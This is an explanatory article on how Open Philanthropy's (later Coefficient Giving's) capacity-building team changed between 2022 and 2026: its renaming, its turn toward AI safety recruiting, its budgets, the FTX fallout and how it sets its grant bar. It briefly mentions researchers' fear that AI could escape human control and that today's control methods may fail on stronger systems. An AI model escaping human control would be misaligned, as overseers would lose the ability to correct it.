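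Zabel had anticipated a version of this. She imagined that the welfare of digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own) might one day seem more important than keeping AI under human control, and that the two goals might conflict. She admitted that people who cared only about existential risk would then be less helpful to effective altruists than people who shared effective altruist values. She considered this "something to watch out for" but not enough to outweigh the case for broader recruiting, and her proposal kept the older route open for people who wanted it.

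A commenter called OllieBase questioned the proposal by imagining that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply told people that good charities were very effective and that they should earn money to donate. He thought that message might have worked well for a while, but that the movement could have taken much longer to identify existential risk as a priority. He said he was disagreeing publicly partly because people have an incentive not to contradict a funder. In the end he found Zabel largely convincing, since many people's priorities had already been stable for some time.

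His example also applies to AI. If transformative AI turned out to be fifty years away, appealing to recruits' own survival would be much less persuasive, but a general habit of looking for the best cause would still be useful. Zabel thought she and her colleagues would probably continue to find it plausible that transformative technology would arrive soon. The funder, Coefficient Giving, has since become more confident of this, writing in its 2026 job advertisement that timelines to transformative AI "appear to be shortening". This supports her prediction about her colleagues' beliefs, but it does not show that transformative AI is near.

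Nick Laing doubted that fear alone would keep people committed. He thought lasting movements needed a deep philosophy, and that many people would agree with a warning about extinction but few would devote their lives to it. He suggested that someone test this by starting a group around that warning without drawing on effective altruists. Vanessa, an AI safety researcher, is at least one counterexample. She wrote that she had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, although she was not a longtermist and was not sure she was an effective altruist. She cared far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, and she saw AI as a threat to all of them.

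Both sides raised concerns about honesty. Zabel disliked leading people to AI through a general movement for doing good. JBentham replied that recruiting people with reasons the recruiters did not find most compelling could be just as dishonest, and suggested that recruiters be open about their own views while appealing to people with different ones. Arepo complained that the warning about "you and your loved ones" misled people if recruiters then ignored nuclear war, climate change and pandemics that would leave some survivors.

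The name "global catastrophic risks" partly answers Arepo, since it covers disasters short of extinction. But it is still much broader than the work. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says the organization focuses primarily on AI and bioengineering. David Nash thought narrower labels would work better for recruiting, because more people, especially senior professionals, are interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a whole. Zabel agreed that some recruiting should be for a single field but suspected that a broader label was still useful for introducing the background ideas.

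### How the team described itself from 2022 to 2026

Cotra's claim that there was no sharp break can be checked against the team's own statements. The 2022 statements come from Open Philanthropy's recruiting page, *Longtermist EA movement-building team*, and Rose's (2022) post, *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*. The 2023 statement of purpose comes from Good Ventures' grant page, *Centre for Effective Altruism*. The later entries come from the team's web page as it stood in 2024 and the 2026 job advertisement.

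| Date | What the team wanted more of |
| --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Attention and resources for problems that threaten "the future of sentient life" |
| August 2022 | People trying to make the long-term future as good as possible |
| June 2023 | People focused on reducing global catastrophic risks |
| 2024 | People who aim to prevent catastrophic events, especially from biotechnology and advanced AI |
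| 2026 | Researchers and practitioners working on transformative AI, and a stronger wider community working on catastrophic risks |

The first change is from making the future good to preventing disaster. "Sentient life" can include animals and digital minds, and someone can improve its future without preventing a catastrophe. Barnes feared that the new name would push aside such work, such as global priorities research and institutional reform. The 2024 page still mentioned "protecting the future of human civilization", so the program had not entirely dropped its concern for the long term.

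Effective altruism also became less prominent in how the funder described the team. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy said that much of the team's work involved growing and supporting the effective altruism community and related ones. It cited an estimate that only 2,000 to 3,000 people were significantly engaged in the movement and said this number should be "far larger". It also looked for applicants who were deeply familiar with effective altruism and longtermism. In the 2026 advertisement, Coefficient Giving instead asked for familiarity with the "global catastrophic risks ecosystem" and described the capacity-building team without mentioning effective altruism. On the 2024 page, which falls somewhere between the two, Open Philanthropy justified the work by "scope-sensitive giving", meaning giving that considers how many people a problem affects. This idea comes from effective altruism,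 but Open Philanthropy presented it without calling it that.

When the program was renamed, its grants changed less than its name. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $7,783,000 to EA Funds, which passes money on to smaller projects. The grant page, Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds*, describes this as part of growing the community of people who work "to improve the long-run future". In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $11 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The grant's purpose was now to reduce catastrophic risks, but CEA's task was still to build and support the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had already used similar words for its CEA grant in 2018.

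The team's interest in AI predated its new name. In March 2022, Claire Zabel put recruitment for AI safety research first on a list of areas where her team might spend tens of millions of dollars more. The rest of the list was less specific to AI and included books and videos on effective altruism, training in careful reasoning, and outreach beyond the English-speaking West. In October 2023, the team advertised jobs under its new name, including one specifically for AI safety capacity building and another for university groups.

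As far as these documents show, Cotra was therefore right about 2023. Open Philanthropy kept funding the same kind of institution, and her phrase "for the last while" allowed for the practice changing before the name did. Her answer does not cover later years, when AI went from one item on Zabel's list to the center of the team's work. The team's 2021 call for outreach projects asked for proposals that looked good from a longtermist point of view. According to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, two calls have since replaced it, one for AI and the other for catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics.

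By 2026, the team had moved further toward AI than its 2023 name suggests, and possibly further than the "medium-sized reallocation" that Zabel proposed. How far depends partly on how one classifies CEA and 80,000 Hours, which Asya Bergal still named as grantees of the team in 2026. Coefficient Giving's fund for catastrophic-risk work outside AI and biosecurity also lists projects that "strengthen the effective altruism movement", if they help direct people and money toward reducing those risks.

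## The argument for funding people rather than projects

The team's rationale stayed the same when its name changed in 2023. Its staff argued that too few capable people were working on catastrophic risks, so a funder could do a great deal of good by finding and training more of them. Claire Zabel made this argument in March 2022, and Asya Bergal restated it for AI four years later in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

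### Why Zabel wanted to evaluate fewer grants

Zabel believed that longtermist projects lacked people more than money, and this changed how she thought her team should spend its time. In her first years she had often asked whether a grant met the bar for funding. By 2022 she expected that most of what the team wanted to fund would meet it. She knew the main grantees well by then, and a grantmaker learns much less from the fifth evaluation of a group than from the first. The team's research also suggested that earlier grants had brought promising people into longtermist work at a reasonable rate. More money had also become available, which lowered the bar.

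More checking does not change the decision on a grant that will pass anyway. Zabel thought grantmakers also spent too long on borderline cases, where a wrong decision matters little because a grant right at the bar does about as much good as whatever else the money would have funded. She wanted her team to use that time to create new opportunities, such as scholarships or open calls for new projects. She regretted asking grantees for too much information for too long, and wished she had argued harder for promising bets with little evidence behind them.

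Zabel also thought the best tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among grants that met the bar. This belief is in some tension with looking less closely at each grant. With differences that large, evaluation could show the team which kinds of project to expand or copy, even if it never changed a yes to a no. But she also planned to spend more time studying the field as a whole, which could partly make up for the reduced scrutiny.

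### Saving time instead of money

Zabel called her team's preference for saving time over money "time-effectiveness". For scholarships and similar programs, the team began to ask how much useful longtermist work it would get for each hour of its own time. Zabel would have preferred to convert hours into dollars and compare total costs, but she had no exchange rate she trusted.

An example with invented figures shows why the exchange rate between money and time matters. Suppose career advice takes $20,000 and 60 hours of skilled people's time for each person who changes career, while a scholarship program takes $100,000 and 15 hours. Advice is the better choice for a funder who values an hour of that time at less than about $1,800, and scholarships are better above that.

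In the comments, one reader took Zabel to mean that scholarships would fail if judged on cost alone. Zabel replied that many would pass, because 80,000 Hours could not use unlimited money for its advisers. She expected the new measure to matter more for people choosing what to work on. For example, someone might assume that mentoring a few promising people for a low salary was the best option because it was cheap, even though buying a lot of online advertising for a good article would achieve more with the same hours.

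Coefficient Giving staff still used this reasoning in spring 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post advertising jobs on the organization's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The AI teams were also putting more effort into identifying organizations the field lacked and finding people to found them, a more active version of what Zabel had wanted.

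Scott, a commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did not see how money could be stuck. He named five organizations that he thought could each put an extra $10 million to good use. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave four reasons why good groups might still lack money:

- They want to depend less on Coefficient Giving.
- They could use more money, but not well enough to meet the bar.
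- They have found new uses for money since their last grant, and staff cannot investigate every such claim.
- They are waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

Only the last two situations result from limited staff time. Hiring more grantmakers would do little for groups in the first two, so the shortage of grantmakers explains only part of the gap that Scott saw.

### The mistakes Zabel feared

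Zabel worried most about "measurability bias", a preference for grants with impressive numbers or credentials. It could affect the team directly, or through the praise grantmakers get for results that sound good. The team might then fund work because it involved very large numbers of people, popular videos or prestigious partners. On reflection, Zabel slightly preferred more targeted work that helped exceptionally promising people get involved and think through the questions that mattered most to their decisions. She expected the risk to grow as the team hired, because she would have to rely more on trust and metrics and less on her own view of each project.

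A commenter called Miranda worried that familiar names and reputations would have too much influence in such a small community, and Zabel agreed that this needed close watching. Relying on reputation takes less work than finding out whether an unknown applicant shares the funder's aims, so a focus on time-effectiveness makes the problem worse by giving the team more reason to trust people it already knows.

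Zabel also caught herself "flinching away" from the most pessimistic arguments about AI, which she heard from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They thought AI would very probably escape human control and that most research meant to prevent this had little hope of success. Large parts of the argument made sense to her, but she feared she had a motive to doubt it, because if it was right, people in her position could achieve much less.

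Many new recruiting projects had started, and she wanted to see early signs within a year or two that the community was growing faster again. If those signs didn't appear, she would be "a lot more pessimistic" about the value of much of her team's work.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal began with a choice between spending a little time on direct work and spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend would almost double the good you do in your lifetime.

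Bergal acknowledged that the argument has two premises, one about how good your own direct work would have been and the other about how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are. She concentrated on the second, citing a survey in which most respondents named a program her team funded among their main influences, along with career stories that she described as partly cherry-picked. She had no rigorous method for estimating the value of direct work, so she offered her intuitions. She thought many of the people only just being hired for AI safety work, at places like METR and Anthropic's safety teams, could found a capacity-building organization or join one early, and would do more good that way.

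Both premises fit into one product:

person-years of direct work gained = people reached × share who change career × counterfactual share × years of work × relative quality

The counterfactual share is the fraction of those career changes that would not have happened without the program. Relative quality compares a year of a recruit's work with a year of the organizer's own direct work, so it falls if the organizer would have been an outstanding researcher. The other factors describe how well persuasion works and how long its effects last.

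Suppose an organizer spends a year running a student group that reaches 40 people. If 5% of them change career, 30% of those changes would not have happened without the group, and each recruit then does 10 years of work 70% as valuable as the organizer's, the gain is 40 × 5% × 30% × 10 × 70% = 4.2 person-years, for which the organizer gave up one year of direct work. These inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them.

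| Change to the example | Person-years gained |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 |
| The counterfactual share is 5% | 0.7 |
| Every recruit would have come anyway, six months later | 0.7 |
| Recruits work for two years | 0.84 |
| Recruits are a tenth as good as the organizer | 0.6 |

With any one of these changes, the organizer would have done better to spend the year on direct work. Organizing beats direct work only if the counterfactual share is at least 7%, and that share is the hardest input to observe because nobody sees what a recruit would otherwise have done. Bergal described Catherine Brewer's path through the Oxford group, and Brewer guessed that the people there had sped things up by about six months. But the group also led to a summer fellowship, so its full effect may have been larger.

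80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies the same reasoning to BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. Its seven staff members could have done at most about 35 person-years of direct work in five years, so even if those careers lasted only two years each, they would produce several times as much work.

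The 10% is an assumption, and the article itself makes it look uncertain. It estimates that just over a thousand people worked full-time on AI risk in 2025, so if both counts use similar definitions, BlueDot has taught most of the field. Many of those students must then have already been on their way into AI safety. The case for BlueDot could hold with a much lower share, since about 2% would be enough to break even with careers of that length and equal quality. 80,000 Hours is not an independent judge of this, because it receives money from Bergal's team and does similar work. Bergal also commented on a draft of the article.

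Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave Bergal a more cautious endorsement. He didn't know how many of the people she had in mind could found or help lead a capacity-building organization, but said those who could should strongly consider it. He compared Redwood with MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, and said it was "very unclear" which approach had produced more. MATS seemed at least competitive to him, and he thought events had discredited any rule of thumb against joining it early. His comparison is good evidence about MATS but provides little evidence about an average new program.

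### Shorter careers

If transformative AI arrives soon, recruits will have fewer years to do useful work. In the student group example, careers have to last about two years and five months for the organizer to break even. One commenter on LessWrong thought that perhaps half of the people entering AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. Another replied that most of the good these people do comes from helping others understand the situation, and very little from their research.

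Bergal answered that short timelines counted somewhat against work with high-school students. This was a change from 2022, when Zabel expected her team to spend more time on projects for that group. Bergal said she had often seen people in other groups, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved.

Another commenter argued that expected donations from employees of the AI company Anthropic made capacity building more urgent. If a lot of money is about to arrive, the field will need people and organizations able to use it, and developing them takes time. A funder could accept both arguments by recruiting people who are nearly ready to work rather than those who need years of education.

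### When several programs claim the same person

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, gave Bergal seven influences on his career, in order of importance: a university effective altruism group, the book *The Precipice*, a workshop called Icecone, a work of *Harry Potter* fan fiction, an online reading group, an application to a research institute, and MATS. If evaluators credited each with 30% of his career, they would count 2.1 careers instead of one.

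The individual estimates could still be right, since Kidd might have dropped out if either the student group or Icecone had been missing. Estimates can also be too low when either of two programs would have been enough. Closing one changes nothing, so each appears worthless, but closing both would lose the recruit.

The staff of a program deciding whether to continue can reasonably ask what would happen if it alone disappeared. A funder that pays for most of the programs has to avoid adding up their answers, because the sum could count the same person more than once. Bergal's team could instead count each person once and compare the total with everything it spent on the programs. This would show whether the programs together were worth their cost, but not which one deserves the next grant.

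### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

If recruiting multiplies a person's work, recruiting recruiters should multiply it again. In the student group example, if all 4.2 person-years went into running more student groups with the same results, the gain would be 4.2 × 4.2, or about 17.6 person-years. But if the true figure is 0.7, the second round reduces it to 0.49. Each extra round also enlarges any error in the estimate, and someone eventually has to do the direct work.

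Asked about such "meta-meta" projects in 2022, Zabel supported experiments but was unsure whether the movement had already gone too far with them. She thought people overlooked how much direct work draws people in by itself. A new research idea opens up smaller questions for others to work on, and a new organization creates jobs for people who could not have founded it. Recruiters who do not understand a problem also have trouble interesting anyone in it, and may put people off with clumsy explanations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research endorsed Bergal's post but put more weight on the role of direct work, saying that people who do it should also spend more of their time on capacity building.

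By 2026 the field seemed short of recruiters and organizers. 80,000 Hours reported an estimate from two field-building organizations that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, but only about 300 would complete fellowships for other roles. Most participants in a program for student group organizers had gone on to pursue research. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run the program.

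### Too few jobs and mentors

Zabel wrote in 2022 that jobs at effective altruist organizations had become easier to get, but that there were still more applicants than jobs. Her claim about a shortage of people can also be true if employers want abilities that few applicants have. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction are suitable, and those few tend to get several offers.

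The value a recruit adds therefore depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If the job would have stayed empty, the student group is still credited with 4.2 person-years. If a runner-up of quality 0.6 would have taken it, a recruit of quality 0.7 adds only 0.1, and the total falls to 0.6 person-years. So the talent-bottleneck argument is strong for finding exceptional people but weak for recruiting more ordinary applicants.

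In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that applications to MATS were growing 80% a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing only 25%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd, who acknowledged his conflict of interest as a founder, saw this as a reason to start more organizations and training programs. Mentors seem to be less of a limit, at least in number, because applications to mentor at MATS were growing even faster, and MATS accepted only 27% of them for its winter 2026 program.

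New organizations could relieve the shortage of jobs. Critics complained that training programs produced more researchers than anyone could hire. MATS replied in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) that three of its alumni had already started teams or organizations that could hire others. One was Apollo Research, whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". A founder can create jobs for many later recruits, but a program cannot count on producing founders.

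### Recruits who end up speeding AI along

Some people trained to work on AI safety take jobs making AI more capable. A commenter under Bergal's post argued that this could still be acceptable. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. Improving the ratio is too easy a test, because any program that sends more than one recruit in eleven into safety would pass, however much the others speed up dangerous technology.

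A more useful comparison is between the harm one capabilities researcher does and the good one safety researcher does. In 2023 MATS judged that one additional typical fellow working on safety did as much good as 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers did harm, partly because it thought most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation that had little bearing on the danger. In the 2026 discussion, someone from MATS raised this estimate to about 100 and said that its alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. Even at the low end of the 2023 range, the one capabilities researcher for every eight safety researchers would cancel only a fifth of one safety researcher's contribution.

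These figures depend on work labeled "safety" actually making AI safer. *What just happened?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned "alignment research" toward making AI more capable. A commenter on Bergal's post raised a related worry that methods for controlling today's systems could speed up AI progress but fail on much more powerful systems. If either is right, some of the eight people in safety jobs should be counted on the other side of the ratio.

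Comparisons of typical researchers also leave out people who found companies. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of capacity building on existential risk. The commenter thought that if those companies count, capacity building had probably done far more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious, and replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits as broadly, including a public record of having worried about these risks for a long time.

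Bergal agreed with Habryka on this. She thought that without the movement the world would face the same risks "more blindly", and that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that her team's programs can do little to speed up its development. The second point is a good reason to keep funding these programs, but it doesn't show whether the earlier ones did more good than harm, because AI attracted much less money when those companies began.

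Habryka's larger objection was to treating capacity building as one kind of thing, because he thought some of it was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a program moves people into positions that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions that reward helping others understand what is happening. Bergal also recommended judging each kind of program separately. If they are right, an average multiplier for the whole team isn't very useful, because it combines gains from some grants with losses from others.

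### Harm from poor outreach

Bergal listed other ways that capacity building can do damage, such as misrepresenting important ideas to a wide public, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. She cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of substantial harm, but her best guess was that the work of groups concerned with catastrophic risks had still been very positive overall.

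80,000 Hours thinks that such harm is much rarer than success and that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It admits this is partly a guess, because people who never get involved are hard to survey. It also warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. In the formula, losing one of them could outweigh gaining several ordinary recruits.

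Recruits may also leave useful work behind. A commenter on LessWrong had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience helping the homeless should switch. Another replied that two doctors who had moved from public health now did excellent work on AI risk. The doctors may have been right to move, but the formula would count the full value of their new work without subtracting the good they could have done for patients.

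Rapid growth can also lower the quality of the people a field attracts. Kidd thought selective programs could filter out weak applicants. A critic replied that selective programs encourage people to game the selection, and that by the end of MATS half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disputed this from his own experience and said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. He conceded that fellows probably spent more time on experiments and less on AI safety strategy than they had three years earlier, but he approved of the change. Neither had measured how well the fellows understood the risk, so these improvements do not rule out the bias toward measurable results that Zabel had feared.

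## Budget, staff and the calls for applications

Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team gave about $17 million in 2019 and over $150 million in 2025. Much of that growth came before November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and another large funder of the same kind of work shut down as a result.

### Yearly totals

Zabel published the totals for 2019 to 2021 in her March 2022 post. Open Philanthropy gave the 2022 figure when it advertised jobs in late 2023, and Bergal gave the one for 2025. The 2023 figure is a rough estimate derived from CEARCH's comparison with 2021.

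| Year | Total | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | about $17 million | Zabel |
| 2020 | about $26 million | Zabel |
| 2021 | about $60 million | Zabel |
| 2022 | over $100 million | Open Philanthropy's job advertisement |
| 2023 | perhaps $120 million | Zabel's 2021 total, doubled |
| 2024 | unknown | |
| 2025 | over $150 million | Bergal |

The 2022 total could be well above $100 million. Open Philanthropy said it was more than double the previous year's, which would put it above $120 million if the previous year's total was Zabel's $60 million. The threefold increase CEARCH gives would put it at $180 million from the same base.

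Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 described the team's work without giving a funding total, and said that its giving on catastrophic risks as a whole "hasn't increased much yet". The closest figure for 2024 is the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding together. The capacity-building team's share can't be worked out from that sum.

The team's giving grew about sixfold or more between 2019 and 2022, and much more slowly afterwards. If CEARCH's count is right, it may not have grown at all between 2022 and 2025. In March 2022 Zabel hoped to double her team's giving several more times if she could hire enough good grantmakers. By 2025 their giving was about two and a half times the 2021 level.

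### What the totals count

Zabel counted commitments, so the full value of a grant falls in the year when Open Philanthropy promises it. Counting payments can give quite different annual totals. For example, Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 for two years of work. All of that is a 2026 commitment, but the payments might be $25 million a year. Open Philanthropy wrote that the team "directed" the 2022 money, and Bergal wrote that it "gave away" the 2025 money, but it is unclear from these words whether they counted commitments or payments.

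Some of the money also goes to groups that pass it on. Zabel warned that this applied to a small part of her commitments for early 2022, and that these groups might later report the same money as their own giving. A total that includes both Open Philanthropy's grant to EA Funds and the grants EA Funds makes with it counts those dollars twice.

By March 2022 the team had already committed more money than in all of 2021. Zabel attributed part of the increase to unusually large grants, which left her "pretty uncertain" about how much the team would give that year.

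Open Philanthropy's public list of grants can't fill the gaps for 2023 and 2024 reliably, for several reasons:

- **Missing detail.** In a comment on Karnofsky's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Haydn Belfield counted about 142 longtermist grants over 18 months. Zabel's team alone reported hundreds for 2022, so many small awards evidently do not have entries of their own.
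- **New labels on old grants.** Open Philanthropy's *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects*, an $85,000 grant from July 2022, now appears under the program's later name, as does the 2017 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- **Later changes.** A training program for AI safety engineers received about $1 million in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy updated the amount that May, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*.
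- **Unpublished grants.** Some grants for AI safety are not public, and *AI safety funder bulletin* gives no total for them.

The move to named funds in November 2025 also made the team's budget harder to determine. The team's AI grants now belong to a fund called Navigating Transformative AI, which also covers technical research and policy. Its general community grants belong to Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, which Coefficient Giving says has given over $400 million. Neither fund's total matches the team's budget.

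These gaps also make it impossible to estimate how much the team spent on AI each year. Even a complete list of grants wouldn't be enough, because the largest general groups serve several causes, and a grant described as "general support" doesn't show how much of it to count as AI spending. Suppose the team gives $90 million to groups that work only on AI and $60 million to general ones like the Centre for Effective Altruism. The AI share is 60% if none of the general groups' work counts as AI, 80% if half does, and 100% if all does.

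The direction of the shift is clearer than its size. In late 2023 the team reported a "large and increasing number" of applications for AI safety capacity building and created a job to handle them. By 2026 most of the organizations that Bergal named as the team's biggest grantees worked mainly on AI.

### What FTX's collapse did

The FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of longtermist projects, mostly through its Future Fund, which supported some of the same organizations as Open Philanthropy. When FTX collapsed, the foundation's money disappeared within days. Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX and had never taken donations from it, but the collapse changed what its own money could achieve.

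Eight months earlier Zabel had argued that the bar for longtermist grants had fallen because so much new money had arrived. By the same logic, two changes now raised it. Projects that had relied on the Future Fund needed another donor, so Open Philanthropy had more good applications to choose from. It also had less to spend. It wrote that its available assets lost almost half their value over 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell.

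Karnofsky announced in November 2022 that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those of Zabel's team. The calls for applications stayed open, but staff stopped evaluating most applications. They made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar, honored existing commitments and protected core grantees from damaging disruption. In December, Open Philanthropy recommended $11,425,000 for the federation of groups that had grown out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support*.

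Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should respond by spending more. One urged it to increase longtermist spending "quite significantly" over the next year or so. Another replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was worth saving, and suggested three months of funding to help people move on to other work. A third pointed out that a funder that expects its bar to fall again should lower it now, because otherwise it will reject projects this year that are better than the ones it funds in two or three years. That argument depends on predicting how much other donors will give, which had just proved very hard.

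Open Philanthropy also set up an emergency application for the Future Fund's grantees. It accepted requests from people in its longtermist areas who had not received some or all of the money FTX had promised them. Grantees who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors and depositors could also apply, though Open Philanthropy had not yet decided how to treat such requests. Donors who could give at least $100,000 could contribute to this effort or ask to see particular kinds of application, if the applicants agreed.

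Zabel's team led the search for these applications, including ones that other teams later funded. The work took up a lot of staff time. Cotra had just begun making grants for technical AI safety that autumn, and she worked full-time on what she called "bailout grants" until about late January. It is unclear how much of the 2022 and 2023 totals went to bailout grants.

### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

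The pause ended around the turn of the year. To decide what it could still afford, Open Philanthropy went through three steps, which Karnofsky described as "very messy" and pragmatic:

1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the past 18 months by asking which they would keep if they could make only one of two. Karnofsky merged their lists, mostly deferring to their judgment. The exercise also covered some grants by FTX-related funders, and sometimes treated the first million dollars of a grant separately from the next.
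2. Staff estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years.
3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and compared the cost of funding everything down to a given tier with that yearly sum.

The calculation in step 2 resembles a mortgage. If money earns a real return *r* each year and has to last *n* years, then

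yearly spending = capital × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At Karnofsky's example return of 5%, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. With a hypothetical $4 billion, that is about $320 million or $220 million a year. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money, and chose a level of spending that, if roughly doubled, would use up the money in about 20 years.

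The resulting policy was to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 grants only under some conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. About 40% of the longtermist dollars from the previous 18 months would have met a bar of tier 4 or better, and about 70% a bar of tier 5 or better. Karnofsky estimated that 55% would have qualified under the new policy, and stressed that the other 45% had not gone to bad grants.

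He did not give a separate figure for the community program. By CEARCH's count, the program's giving fell by about a third in 2023, less than a 45% cut. The smaller drop would make sense if projects left without FTX funding replaced some of those that no longer qualified, or if Zabel's grants had ranked better than average.

Karnofsky acknowledged that it would be better in theory to apply the "last dollar" test directly, by estimating how much good each grant does per dollar. He had seen several attempts at this, but none had produced advice he trusted enough to follow. The method he used instead makes the bar depend heavily on the funders' wealth, so a student group can lose its grant when Meta's share price falls, even though nobody has learned anything about the group.

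Grantmakers understood the funding bar by comparing new proposals with past grants, but applicants could not do the same because they did not know which tier those grants were in. A commenter called weeatquince wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the ranking, partly because people hesitate to start organizations when they can't tell what the main funder will support. Another, Aleks_K, worried that readers would take a judgment about one grant as a verdict on the whole organization. Several grantees, including the leaders of Rethink Priorities and LessWrong, offered to have their own tiers published. Jonas Vollmer made the same offer for the Atlas Fellowship, then withdrew it because he did not trust the community to interpret the tiers correctly. Others suggested telling each grantee its tier privately, which would have avoided most of these problems.

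Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar for grants even after its assets had recovered about half their losses. In its review of 2023, it planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if it found enough grants that met the bar. It estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by around 50% a year, though it saw early signs of a slowdown.

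### From application to decision

In 2021 Zabel and Bergal opened the team's call for outreach projects. Applicants first sent a proposal of under 750 words, and the team asked for more information if it was interested. It aimed to answer everyone within two months. Applicants with only a rough idea could ask for a "planning grant" to develop it for up to three months.

Rose reported the results after a year. The call had drawn 94 applications, about 24 of which seemed to have nothing to do with effective altruism or longtermism. The other 70 ended as follows:

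| Outcome | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Funded | 25 |
| Rejected | 28 |
| Referred to the EA Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund | 15 |
| Still under evaluation | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |

About 36% of relevant applications succeeded, and the average grant was at least $200,000. Rose wrote that the program lacked good applications, not money. But grants through the call totaled only a little over $5 million in its first year, a small part of the team's budget. The team gave most of its money in other ways, such as renewals for established groups and separate calls for scholarships, student organizers, university courses and translations.

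Once a proposal looks promising, one grantmaker takes responsibility for it. The grantmaker investigates whether Open Philanthropy should fund the project, how much to give and for how long, then writes up the reasons and submits the grant for internal approval. Other staff arrange the payment. The grantmaker later checks on progress and advises on renewal. The team saves time on common requests by using fixed rules, such as a formula that sets travel stipends.

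The approval step has changed several times. In the early days, staff just emailed Cari Tuna. By early 2024 Berger wrote that Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had become more involved again, so some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone now reflected the couple's views. That year Good Ventures also withdrew from a few causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and changed its rules so that a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

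After the 2023 renaming, two calls replaced the outreach call. One is for work that builds society's capacity to deal with the risks of transformative AI. The other is for programs and events on effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and other subjects. It covers conferences, courses, fellowships, retreats and similar activities for people at any stage of their careers, and the team expected to decide most applications within eight weeks.

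The new calls made AI a category of its own and put effective altruism in a list with several other topics. Open Philanthropy wrote that an applicant's choice of call was unlikely to affect the decision, so the division matters mainly for projects that fit neither call. Through the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy had funded *Asterisk*, a magazine of ideas from in and around effective altruism. A similar magazine is not a program or an event, so its founder would now have to use the team's general application form unless the magazine was mainly about AI.

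By 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI teams were relying less on open calls and more on their own search for founders. This search takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving said it had to close one of its calls to make the change. In September it launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious AI safety projects. Bergal's team still accepted applications at any time, but applicants with their own ideas now compete for staff time with projects the funder wants to start.

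### How many people decide

The team grew from four members in early 2022 to 11 by March 2026, when it made up about a third of Coefficient Giving's staff working on AI grants.

The team's $60 million in 2021 comes to $15 million for each of its four staff members. In 2022, the average would have been over $25 million if the team still had four people, but it may have grown during the year. In 2025, $150 million across 11 people comes to about $14 million each. These averages are rough because some staff run programs or organize the team's work instead of investigating grants, and the team often helps with other teams' grants.

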